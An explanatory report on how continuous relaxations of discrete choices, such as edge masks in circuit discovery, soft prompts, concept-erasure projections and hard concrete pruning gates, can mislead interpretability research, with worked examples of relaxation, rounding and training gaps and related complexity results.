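# When continuous relaxations of discrete choices mislead alignment and interpretability research

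## What is a continuous relaxation, and why do interpretability researchers use one?

A continuous relaxation replaces a choice between separate options, such as keeping or dropping a connection in a neural network, with a quantity that can take any value in between. A computer can adjust that quantity in small steps and turn it back into a choice at the end. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes from its internal parts. They use relaxations because many of their questions have too many possible answers to check one by one.

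In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) split GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, into components joined by some 32,000 connections. They searched for the few connections that make the model continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Each connection is either included or left out, so even in this small model there are 2^32,000 possible selections, a number with more than 9,600 digits. Their search selected 68 connections.

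Nobody can try all the candidates, and there may be no shortcut. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple networks that also serve as a building block of language models. They proved that many versions of the search are NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. For many versions, they also ruled out efficient algorithms that are guaranteed to come close to the best answer. These are worst-case results, so a particular model could still be easier.

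Conmy and colleagues found their 68 connections with a greedy search called ACDC. It starts from the whole network, works backward from the output, and deletes each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. This takes one trial per connection, which is practical for GPT-2 Small but much less so for CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 3.88 million connections. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, warns that deleting one thing at a time can miss backup components, which become active only when the primary ones are gone. A relaxation instead lets all the connections vary together.

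### Activations, embeddings and gradients

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. The numbers the layers compute are called activations. They change with the input, while the model's weights, set during training, stay the same. In a transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, each component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components. A connection, or edge, is one earlier component's contribution to that sum.

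A loss is a single number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the wanted ones. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each adjustable number, meaning how steeply the loss rises when that number increases slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every adjustable number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so it can adjust millions of numbers at once. It can't be applied directly to a switch with only two positions, because the switch can't move by a small step and the loss therefore has no slope for it.

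### Replace, optimize, round

A circuit is a subset of a model's components or connections that researchers propose as the explanation for one behavior. To test it, they ablate everything outside it, overwriting those activations with zeros, averages, or values from a different input. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from a different input because more interpretability projects had used them. They also cite Lawrence Chan and colleagues' argument that zeros and averages take a model too far from the states it could really be in. Faithfulness is how closely the ablated model's outputs match the full model's. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers commonly take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches about 80 percent faithfulness.

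*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applies a continuous relaxation to this search, following the three steps in order.

They begin by replacing the discrete choice. Each edge gets a number z between 0 and 1, and the list of all these numbers is the mask. Suppose an earlier component produces the activation y on the real sentence and ỹ on a corrupted one, for instance the same sentence with a different name in it. The later component then receives

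z·y + (1 − z)·ỹ.

The edge is intact at z = 1 and ablated at z = 0. At z = 0.4, the component receives a blend that neither sentence would have produced, so the worry about unreal states applies again in a new form. In a model with only three edges, the eight possible circuits are the corners of a cube, and the relaxation adds the rest of the cube.

Gradient descent then adjusts the mask while the model's weights stay fixed. The loss has two parts. The first is the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which measures how much they differ and is zero when they agree exactly. The second is a penalty that pushes the mask toward a target number of closed edges. The optimization took 3,000 steps for GPT-2 Small.

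The last step is rounding, which converts the relaxed solution into a discrete one by setting entries above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. Bhaskar and colleagues averaged all the mask entries, treated that average as the share of edges to keep, and searched for the threshold that keeps this share, rather than defaulting to 0.5. The threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8, so an edge with a mask value of 0.4 could be included in the circuit in one run and excluded in another.

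Relaxed search can be much faster than greedy search. With 400 example sentences and equally sparse circuits, ACDC took more than eleven hours on one GPU, while Bhaskar and colleagues' relaxed search took 49 minutes and found a more faithful circuit. Not every relaxation outperforms greedy search, however. Conmy and colleagues had adapted an older mask-training method that masks whole components instead of edges, and ACDC recovered the known circuits better than this method on three of five test tasks.

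Not every method follows this order. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, round the mask every time they run the model during training and use a smooth substitute only to compute the gradient. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) does not round at all. It redefines a circuit as an assignment of a real number to every edge and calls the result a "soft circuit". *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) adds a condition to the rounding. If a block's mask rounds to zero, all the neurons inside the block are removed too, whatever their own masks were.

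The rest of this report uses four terms. The discrete object is what the researcher ultimately wants, here a set of edges. A fractional solution is a relaxed solution with values strictly between the allowed ones, such as the mask entry of 0.4. The relaxation gap is the difference in score between the best relaxed solution and the best discrete one. The rounding gap, which many papers call the discretization gap, is the change in score when a particular trained solution is rounded. Researchers can measure the rounding gap by running the model before and after rounding. The relaxation gap is harder to measure because it depends on the best discrete solution, which nobody could compute in the first place.

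### Four uses

Circuit discovery is one of four places where this pattern appears in alignment and interpretability work, and prompting is another. A hard prompt is a string of vocabulary tokens, so finding a good one means searching over such strings. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) instead trained a soft prompt, a short sequence of free vectors placed before the input's embeddings. Training adjusts only these vectors and leaves the rest of the model fixed. For the 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 adjustable numbers. The vectors need not match any token's embedding, so to interpret them, Lester and colleagues looked up the tokens whose embeddings point in the most similar direction. They used these tokens only for interpretation. Their goal was good performance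 on language tasks, so they used the soft prompt itself for those.

Concept erasure changes a model's representations so that a class of predictors can't recover a concept such as gender. The geometry behind it treats a vector of D activations as a point in D-dimensional space. A linear subspace is the set of points reachable by adding multiples of a few fixed directions, such as a line or a plane through the origin. The orthogonal projection onto a subspace moves each point to the nearest point in that subspace. It is given by a symmetric matrix P with P² = P, where the second condition means that projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once. To delete a single direction w of length 1, one uses P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. This projection sets a vector's component along w to zero and keeps the components perpendicular to w.

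Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search for the k directions whose removal does most to stop linear classifiers from recovering the concept. The choice is discrete because each direction is either kept in full or removed, even though the directions themselves can rotate smoothly. A projection multiplies by either 1 or 0 along each of its own axes, and these multipliers are its eigenvalues. The relaxation allows eigenvalues anywhere between 0 and 1, as long as their sum stays fixed, and the set of all such matrices is the Fantope. At the end, Ravfogel and colleagues keep the axes with the largest eigenvalues in full and delete the other k. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which presents a later method for stopping nonlinear predictors from recovering a concept, also finishes by moving to the nearest true projection, but acknowledges that the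 unrounded matrix may erase the concept better.

Many of the techniques come from pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) give each weight a gate that is either on or off, so a network with n weights has 2^n possible gate settings. They relax the gates to random values between 0 and 1, with a nonzero probability of being exactly 0, and train the gates and weights together. A gate that finishes at 0.4 causes no trouble in pruning, because multiplying it into its weight gives a smaller weight and leaves an ordinary network.

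| Use | Discrete object | Relaxed object | Rounding rule | Who relies on the discrete result, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | A set of edges, each in or out | One mask value between 0 and 1 per edge | Threshold, chosen to keep a given share of edges (Bhaskar and colleagues) | Interpretability researchers, as an account of how the model produces a behavior |
| Soft prompts | A string of vocabulary tokens | A sequence of free vectors | Nearest token embedding (Lester and colleagues) | Researchers who want to read the prompt, or to reproduce its effect with text |
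| Concept erasure | A projection that deletes k directions and keeps the rest | A matrix in the Fantope | Keep the axes with the largest eigenvalues, delete the other k (Ravfogel and colleagues) | Engineers, to reduce bias in a classifier; researchers, to test what a model uses a concept for |
| Pruning | A network with some weights or units missing | Random gates with values between 0 and 1 | Remove whatever has a gate of exactly 0, and multiply the other gates into the weights (Louizos and colleagues) | Engineers, for faster and cheaper computation |

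### Compressing a model and describing it

Engineers prune a network to get a smaller one that works, so if pruning hurts performance, they train the network further. *ReCal* (2026) describes a common sequence for language models, in which the pruned model trains first on answers written by the original model, then on text it generates itself, with the original as its teacher. *ShortOPD* (2026) recommends a version of that second stage as the default after structured pruning, which removes whole units or layers. Its evidence comes from only two sizes of one model family.

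Retraining does not make up for every bad choice of what to remove. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) compared quick pruning followed by light fine-tuning against careful optimization of the masks alone. Fine-tuning improved the quickly pruned models, but the gains leveled off below what the optimized masks achieved. So the choice of what to remove matters to engineers too, but they can judge the final network by its performance, whether or not it works the way the original did.

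A circuit has to meet a different standard because researchers offer it as a description of an existing model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes the usual test, which is to run the model with only the selected edges active and all weights unchanged. Researchers therefore can't use retraining to recover accuracy lost when the mask is rounded from fractional to binary values, because the resulting circuit would describe the retrained network and leave open how the original works. A small loss from rounding doesn't prove that the description is correct, either. Bhaskar and colleagues caution that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the computation in the full model.

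The same holds for a prompt offered as an explanation of a fixed model's behavior. Concept erasure can serve either engineering or interpretability. When Ravfogel and colleagues used it to make a profession classifier fairer, they retrained the classifier's last layer after the projection. A researcher who deletes a concept to find out whether a model relies on it can't retrain a layer without changing the model under study.

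Alignment researchers care about circuits because a circuit is evidence about how a model reaches its outputs, which test results alone don't establish. For example, Gao and colleagues saw from a bracket-counting circuit that their small model averages over the preceding text. They predicted that long lists would cause the model to close brackets wrongly, and confirmed this on the unpruned model.

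Researchers study prompts to learn what triggers a behavior. If a string of ordinary words gets a model to help with something harmful, a user could type the same words, and a tester can look for similar strings. A soft prompt with the same effect shows only that some vectors trigger the behavior, and there may be no text close to those vectors.

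## When does the best relaxed solution coincide with the best discrete one?

A relaxation adds options without taking any away. A mask may take values between 0 and 1, but it can still consist of nothing but 0s and 1s. Likewise, a soft prompt can equal a row of token embeddings, and the Fantope includes every true projection of the chosen rank. If the relaxed loss at such a point equals the loss of the discrete object it stands for, the best relaxed solution must be at least as good as the best discrete one, because the best discrete one is among the candidates. Write R\*_rel for the lowest loss that any relaxed solution achieves and R\*_disc for the lowest loss of any discrete one. Then

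R\*_rel ≤ R\*_disc.

This makes the relaxed optimum a lower bound on the discrete one. If no mask, fractional or binary, has a loss below 0.3, then no circuit does either. If the best relaxed solution contains only 0s and 1s, it is also the best discrete solution.

The bound holds only if the relaxed and discrete problems match. A soft prompt of five vectors gives a bound for prompts of five tokens but not for prompts of fifty. The loss and data must also be the same, so the discrete solution can have the lower loss on fresh examples. Most importantly, only the relaxed optimum gives the bound, and gradient descent on a neural network isn't guaranteed to reach it. A trained mask with a loss of 0.3 therefore doesn't show that every circuit has a loss of at least 0.3.

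### Four gaps

In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) considers the relaxation gap and the rounding gap alongside two others, the training gap and the discrete optimality gap. Each unit in a logic gate network applies a simple operation, such as AND or OR, to two bits. Training relaxes the choice of operation to a weighted mixture, and rounding keeps the operation with the largest weight in each unit. The same definitions apply to masks and prompts. Here R_rel is the loss of the relaxed solution that training found, and R_disc is its loss after rounding.

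| Gap | Definition | Sign | Can an experimenter measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gap | R_rel − R\*_rel | Zero or positive | Only where the relaxed optimum is known; a better run shows that the gap is at least so large |
| Relaxation gap | R\*_rel − R\*_disc | Zero or negative | Only on problems small enough to solve both versions exactly |
| Rounding gap | R_disc − R_rel | Either | Yes, by running the model before and after rounding |
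| Discrete optimality gap | R_disc − R\*_disc | Zero or positive | Not usually; any better discrete solution shows that the gap is at least so large |

The first three gaps add up to the fourth, since the intermediate terms cancel. Somebody who wants the best circuit needs a small discrete optimality gap, but the gap that papers can report is the rounding gap. Because the relaxation gap is never positive, the discrete optimality gap is at most the training gap plus the rounding gap. So if a run reached the relaxed optimum and lost nothing in rounding, it would have found the best discrete solution. A small rounding gap alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the training gap could be large.

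### Blending two components

In an interpolation relaxation, a mask entry of 0.4 sets the blend of original and replacement activations, as in the edge masks described earlier, and the model runs once. In a sampling relaxation, 0.4 is a probability. The computer draws a yes or no for each component, runs the model on the resulting circuit, and averages the loss over many draws. The two relaxations use the same cube of masks and give the same loss at its corners, where every entry is 0 or 1, but they can give different losses everywhere else.

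A two-component model illustrates what blending can do. The first component contributes 2 to the output and the second −1, so the full model outputs the target value of 1. A dropped component contributes 0. The loss is the squared error plus 0.1 for each component kept.

| Circuit | Output | Squared error | Size penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First only | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
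| Second only | −1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The best circuit keeps both components. Under interpolation with mask values z₁ and z₂, the output is 2z₁ − z₂ and the loss is

(2z₁ − z₂ − 1)² + 0.1(z₁ + z₂).

The error is e = 2z₁ − z₂ − 1. The slope of the loss is 4e + 0.1 in z₁ and −2e + 0.1 in z₂. If z₁ is strictly between 0 and 1 at the minimum, the slope in z₁ must be zero there, which gives e = −0.025. The slope in z₂ is then 0.15, so z₂ must be 0 at the minimum, since otherwise lowering it would reduce the loss. Setting z₂ = 0 and e = −0.025 gives z₁ = 0.4875. The loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so the point (0.4875, 0) is the best in the whole square. Its loss is 0.000625 + 0.04875, or about 0.049.

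A threshold of 0.5 then keeps nothing, and the loss rises to 1. A threshold below 0.4875 keeps only the first component, for a slightly higher loss of 1.1. No positive threshold returns both, because the second entry is exactly 0. A researcher who read this mask as a description of the model would conclude that the second component plays no part, but that component reduces the output from 2 to 1. The relaxed solution gets nearly the same output with a smaller penalty by using half of the first component, which the real model cannot do.

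Lowering the penalty doesn't help. For any small positive penalty λ per component, the optimum is z₁ = ½ − λ/8 and z₂ = 0, which approaches (½, 0) as λ shrinks. With no penalty, every point on the line segment from (½, 0) to (1, 1) has zero loss, so the loss doesn't distinguish the correct circuit, (1, 1), from the other points.

Squared error curves upward as the blend changes, so its minimum can fall between the corners. If the blended loss were linear or curved downward in each mask value, some corner would always be optimal. There is no reason to expect either in a deep network, because later layers process the blends nonlinearly.

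A relaxation gap also depends on the ablation rule, which sets what replaces a dropped component. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using the constant that minimizes the ablated model's loss. In the two-component model, constants of 2 and −1 could then replace the two components, giving the empty circuit a loss of 0. The best discrete answer would change from "both" to "none", even though the model is the same. Li and Janson also tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", ablating one component at a time. For the median component, the rise in loss under their method was 11 percent of the rise under replacement by zero and 33 percent of the rise under replacement by the mean.

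### Why sampling has no relaxation gap

Under the sampling relaxation, the expected loss is a weighted average of the fixed losses of the discrete circuits, so it can't be lower than the best circuit's loss. Setting the probabilities to exactly 0 or 1 to select that circuit achieves the same loss. The relaxation gap is therefore zero for any loss function and any model, however nonlinear.

When the draws are independent, there is also a way to move from any set of probabilities to a circuit without losing anything. Take one component i and hold the other probabilities fixed. Let A be the average loss over the draws that keep it and B the average loss over the draws that drop it. Neither depends on pᵢ, the probability of keeping it, because the other draws don't depend on what happens to component i. The expected loss is

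pᵢ·A + (1 − pᵢ)·B,

which is a straight line in pᵢ and so has its lowest point at one end. Set pᵢ to 1 if A is smaller and to 0 otherwise, and the expected loss can't rise. Then recompute A and B for the next component and do the same. After the last component, the result is a corner of the cube whose loss is no higher than the expected loss at the start. Gerlach gives this argument for logic gate networks, where each unit chooses among up to 16 operations. The procedure is known as the method of conditional expectations. The obstacle in practice is that exact values of A and B require an average over exponentially many ways to complete the network, so a researcher has to estimate them.

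For the two-component model, the expected loss works out to

1 + 0.1p₁ + 3.1p₂ − 4p₁p₂.

The expected loss is 1.6 when both probabilities are one half. Suppose we settle the first component before the second. We keep the first, because the average loss is 0.65 with it and 2.55 without it. We then keep the second as well, because that gives a loss of 0.2 rather than 1.1, and the result is the best circuit. If we start with the second component instead, we drop it, because the average loss is 2.15 with it and 1.05 without it. Keeping the first would then give a loss of 1.1, so we drop that too and end with the empty circuit, which has a loss of 1. Both orders give a loss below 1.6, but only the first finds the optimum, because the argument guarantees only that the final loss will be no higher than the expected loss at the starting probabilities.

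The same model shows how the two relaxations differ. Suppose the mask values and the probabilities are the same numbers. The sampled loss then equals the interpolated loss plus the variance of the output,

4p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂).

This extra term is zero only at the corners, so sampling penalizes fractional values in a way that blending doesn't. At the solution (0.4875, 0), the interpolated loss is 0.049, but the variance adds almost exactly 1, so the sampled loss is 1.049. Blending in about half of the first component gives an output close to the target, whereas sampling that component gives an output of either 0 or 2 and never the target. This exact relation requires a squared error and an output that is a plain sum of components. In a deep network, as Gerlach points out, passing blended values forward doesn't generally give the average output of the discrete networks, so the difference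 between the two losses needn't be a simple variance.

### Local minima

Even when the relaxation gap is zero, gradient descent may not reach the optimum. At a corner, the slope of the expected loss in pᵢ is the difference in loss between the circuit with component i and the circuit without it. A circuit is therefore a local minimum of the sampling relaxation if every addition or removal of a single component increases the loss.

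The empty circuit in the example meets this condition. Adding only the first component raises the loss from 1 to 1.1, and adding only the second raises it to 4.1. Only adding both lowers the loss. Near (0, 0), the one term that lowers the loss, −4p₁p₂, is a product of two small numbers, so the linear terms 0.1p₁ and 3.1p₂ outweigh it. Gradient descent that starts nearby closes both gates and stops at a loss five times the optimum.

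Whether this happens depends on the starting point. If descent acts directly on the probabilities in very small steps, it reaches the full circuit when p₁ + p₂ starts above 0.8 (for example, at 0.5 each) and the empty circuit when the sum starts below 0.8 (for example, at 0.3 each). Greedy search also depends on where it starts. A search for the lowest loss that started from the whole model and removed one component at a time, which is the direction ACDC takes, would stop immediately at the correct answer. A search that started with nothing and added one component at a time would never leave the empty circuit.

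The two relaxations can thus return the same wrong circuit for different reasons. In both columns below the final answer is "none":

| Gap | Interpolation, rounded from (0.4875, 0) | Sampling, stuck at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Training gap | 0 | 0.8 |
| Relaxation gap | −0.151 | 0 |
| Rounding gap | 0.951 | 0 |
| Discrete optimality gap | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An experimenter who measured only the rounding gap would see a serious problem in the first case and a perfect result in the second. Restarting the optimizer from different points could expose the second failure, but it wouldn't help with the first, where the optimizer has already found the best relaxed solution.

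Tests of finished circuits can also fail to reveal that a smaller circuit exists. Adolfi and colleagues distinguish a minimal circuit, no part of which would do the job alone, from a minimum circuit, the smallest one anywhere in the network that does the job. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examine the formal tests that Wang and colleagues proposed for faithfulness, completeness (roughly, that the circuit leaves out nothing the model uses for the behavior) and minimality. They construct a circuit that passes all three even though a smaller circuit also passes them, so passing a minimality test is weak evidence that a search has found the smallest circuit. They also show that removing components can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "complete".

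### Size budgets

The corner argument relies on moving each probability to 0 or 1 regardless of the others, which a limit on the expected number of edges can prevent. Suppose the loss is 0 if a circuit keeps both of two edges and 1 otherwise, and the expected number of edges may be at most 1. Under independent sampling, the expected loss is 1 − p₁p₂, with p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. The product p₁p₂ is largest when both probabilities are ½, so the best relaxed loss is 1 − ¼ = 0.75. Every circuit with at most one edge has a loss of 1, so the relaxation gap is −0.25, even though this is a sampling relaxation.

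The fractional solution gets its advantage from circuits that the budget was meant to exclude. A quarter of the draws contain no edge, half contain one and a quarter contain both. Only the draws with both edges reduce the loss, and they exceed the budget. The average size is still 1 because the empty draws offset them. Rounding can't preserve the advantage, because keeping both edges exceeds the budget and keeping one or neither gives a loss of 1.

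Longer chains behave the same way. If ten edges are all necessary and the budget is nine, the best relaxed solution keeps each edge with probability 0.9. All ten are then present in about 35 percent of draws (0.9¹⁰), so the expected loss is about 0.65, while every circuit within the budget has a loss of 1. The discrepancy is larger if the edges don't have to be sampled independently. In the two-edge case, keeping both edges half the time and neither edge the other half gives an expected size of 1 and an expected loss of 0.5.

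A fixed penalty per edge avoids this problem, because the expected penalty is also linear in each probability and the corner argument still holds. With a penalty of λ per edge, the total loss is 1 for the empty circuit, 1 + λ for a single edge and 2λ for both edges. Both edges are best when λ is below 0.5, and the empty circuit is best when it is above. But no penalty makes a one-edge circuit best, so a researcher who wants a circuit of a particular size may find that raising the penalty skips that size. Bhaskar and colleagues set a target for the number of closed edges, which works more like a limit on circuit size than a fixed penalty.

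### L1 and count penalties

How the penalty measures size also matters. An L1 penalty charges for the sum of the absolute mask values, as the 0.1(z₁ + z₂) term did above. Take a single component that contributes 1 toward a target of 1. With interpolation and an L1 penalty, the loss is

(z − 1)² + λz,

and the minimum is at z = 1 − λ/2. At λ = 0.1 the mask value is 0.95, although the component is plainly worth keeping. The penalty has the same slope λ at every positive value, so it pulls on open gates as hard as on nearly closed ones. Near z = 1 the squared error is almost flat and offers little resistance.

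A count penalty adds λ to the loss for any nonzero value, whatever its size. The penalty is the same at 0.95 as at 1, so the squared error alone determines the nonzero value, and z settles at exactly 1. The component stays if λ is below 1 and goes if λ is above 1. But the penalty jumps at zero and is flat elsewhere, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Sampling provides a slope, because the expected count for a yes-or-no gate is the probability p that the gate is on. The expected loss here is (1 − p) + λp, which for λ below 1 keeps falling until p = 1. Louizos and colleagues apply the same idea to gates that can also take values in between, by penalizing the probability that a gate is nonzero instead of its size.

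A count penalty removes shrinkage, but it doesn't make a blended mask discrete. In the two-component model, a penalty of 0.1 for every nonzero entry moves the interpolation optimum from (0.4875, 0) to (0.5, 0), where the loss is 0.1. Shrinkage accounted for only that small difference, and the rest of the distance from the correct mask, (1, 1), comes from blending.

### How much rounding can change the loss

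If a trained mask is already close to 0s and 1s, it seems that rounding should change little. A Lipschitz bound makes this precise. A loss is Lipschitz with constant K if moving the solution by a distance d never changes the loss by more than K·d. It follows that

|rounding gap| ≤ K × (distance from the trained solution to the rounded one).

*PEML* (Chowdhury, Zawad and colleagues, 2026) states a bound of this kind for a method that adapts one language model to many tasks. The relaxation mixes several candidate operations for producing a continuous prompt, with weights that add up to 1, and rounding keeps the operation with the largest weight. If that weight is at least 1 − ε, the other weights add up to at most ε, and rounding changes the loss by at most 2Kε. The paper reports a rounding gap of 0.7 percentage points. The proof needs a repair because it assumes that the gradient of the loss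 is Lipschitz and then uses the same constant for the loss itself. The loss does have a finite Lipschitz constant, since the weights lie in a bounded set, but that constant is the steepest slope of the loss on the set and can be much larger than the gradient's constant.

The bound is vacuous when K times the distance exceeds the whole range of possible losses, which already happens in the two-component model. The interpolated loss is steepest at (0, 1), where the gradient has length 8.9. Rounding (0.4875, 0) to (0, 0) covers a distance of 0.4875, so the bound allows the loss to change by about 4.3. The worst circuit has a loss of only 4.1, so the bound excludes nothing. The bound is looser for large masks because small distances add up. If every mask entry for the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 Small is only 0.01 away from its rounded value, rounding moves the mask by 0.01 × √32,000, or about 1.8,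 compared with 1 for flipping a single edge completely.

Gerlach proves that rounding a relaxed network can give a bad result even when every gate is nearly certain. Consider 100 gates that each add 0.64 to the output when on, and labels that equal 1 with probability 0.64 and 0 otherwise. Under squared error, the best constant prediction is 0.64. A relaxed network can produce it by giving every gate a weight of 0.01 for "on" and 0.99 for "off", since 100 × 0.01 × 0.64 = 0.64. This network is a global optimum of the relaxation, but rounding turns every gate off, so the output falls to 0 and the loss rises by 0.64², or 0.4096. A discrete network with exactly one gate on has the same loss as the relaxed optimum.

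With a million gates each set to one millionth, the increase is still 0.4096. The distance to the rounded solution shrinks toward zero as the number of gates grows, but the loss becomes steeper at least as fast, so the Lipschitz bound on the gap does not shrink to zero. The training gap and the relaxation gap are both zero, and the entire increase comes from rounding each gate separately when the gates matter only through their sum. This solution is not optimal under the sampling relaxation, because independent draws make the number of open gates vary from 0 upward, which puts the expected loss about 0.41 above the optimum.

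### What complexity theory rules out

In their hardness results, Adolfi and colleagues define a circuit as a set of neurons. The basic problem is to find at most u neurons in a network that reproduce its output on a given input when all the others are removed. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed answer is quick to check. Their proof translates CLIQUE, the problem of finding k points in a graph that are all connected to one another, into a circuit problem, so a fast method for finding circuits would also be a fast method for finding cliques.

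They reach the same classification for several other searches on given inputs, including the search for a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output and the search for a small set that changes the output when clamped to a fixed value. A third, which is close to the way researchers test circuits in language models, is the search for a small set of neurons whose activations, copied from one input, make the network give that input's output on other inputs too. If a circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the basic problem becomes complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class most theorists believe is harder than NP. Even checking a proposed circuit then requires ruling out a failure on any input.

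Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit that reproduces an output and is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest such circuit, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. These theorems require the circuit to reproduce the output exactly, and some of the proofs use networks with binary inputs and outputs. Adolfi and colleagues leave circuits that match only approximately to future work, so the theorems don't directly cover a search for a circuit with 80 percent faithfulness. Adolfi and colleagues also think the experimental evidence so far suggests that trained networks are not easier than the worst case.

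Given this hardness, no polynomial-time procedure that relaxes, optimizes and rounds can return the smallest circuit for every network unless P = NP. At least one of the gaps must therefore remain for some networks, and which one depends on the relaxation. With sampling and a fixed penalty per component, the relaxed optimum is the discrete optimum, so finding it is just as hard, and the difficulty appears as local minima. The blended loss in the two-component model was convex and easy to minimize, but the difficulty returned at the rounding step.

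NP-hardness doesn't prove that a search must take exponential time. Theorists used to draw that conclusion from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In 3-SAT, the task is to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three yes-or-no variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables n. An internal Claude model discovered the result, which has a formal version in the proof language Lean. OpenAI also published a refutation. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer can hold. The refutation therefore gives circuit researchers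 no faster method. They can no longer cite lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, but the NP-hardness results above don't assume it.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard relaxation (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Nobody has shown that circuit discovery is one of these problems.

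Some weaker questions about circuits can be answered efficiently. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. The rest of the circuit may include any number of unnecessary neurons. Such a circuit can be found quickly by removing neurons one after another until the output changes, then putting the last one back. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which runs in polynomial time, is well suited to this problem but unlikely to solve the harder one of finding a minimal circuit of limited size. The same reasoning applies to a mask trained by gradient descent for a few thousand steps.

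## What happens to partly open gates when a network is made discrete?

A pruned network can fold a partly open gate into the weight it multiplies, so the gate matters only when every gate must end at 0 or 1. Pruning researchers designed the gates that circuit researchers later borrowed, and they have also measured how much rounding degrades performance. Researchers who use relaxations to design neural networks or build them out of logic gates have measured this too.

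### The hard concrete gate

Louizos and colleagues needed a gate that is often exactly 0 but that gradient descent can still adjust. They rejected two existing options. The straight-through estimator rounds in the forward pass and ignores the rounding when computing gradients, which makes the gradients biased. The concrete distribution, a smooth imitation of a coin flip, never produces an exact 0. Their hard concrete distribution modifies the concrete one. Each gate has one trainable parameter, log α, and a draw takes four steps:

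1. Draw a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, with s̄ = 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Clip it to the range from 0 to 1, with z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

A higher log α makes high values of z more likely. The temperature β, which Louizos and colleagues set to 2/3, controls how strongly the draws gather near the two ends. Clipping sets stretched values below 0 to exactly 0 and those above 1 to exactly 1. The randomness comes only from u, so the computer can hold u fixed and calculate how z changes with log α.

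The penalty charges for the probability that a gate is nonzero, and this probability has a simple formula. The gate is nonzero when s̄ > 0, which means s > 1/12. Applying the inverse of the sigmoid to both sides gives

log u − log(1 − u) + log α > −β ln 11.

For any t, log u − log(1 − u) exceeds −t with probability σ(t), so the gate is nonzero with probability σ(log α + β ln 11), or about σ(log α + 1.6). The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities over all gates. It is smooth in log α, so gradient descent can lower it.

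After training, Louizos and colleagues remove the randomness and give each gate the fixed value

ẑ = min(1, max(0, 1.2σ(log α) − 0.1)).

This is 0 only if σ(log α) is at most 1/12, and 1 only if σ(log α) is at least 11/12. Those limits correspond to log α = −ln 11 and log α = ln 11, or about −2.4 and 2.4. Every gate with a parameter between them stays fractional at test time. The next table compares the random gate used in training with the fixed gate used afterward:

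| log α | Chance of exactly 0 | Chance of a fractional value | Chance of exactly 1 | Test-time value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1 |

Gates usually start inside the fractional range, where log α is between −2.4 and 2.4. Louizos and colleagues chose the initial log α so that α/(α + 1) was about equal to the network's dropout rate, the share of units that ordinary training switches off at random. Any dropout rate between 1/12 and 11/12 puts the initial log α in the fractional range, and a gate leaves that range only if training moves it out.

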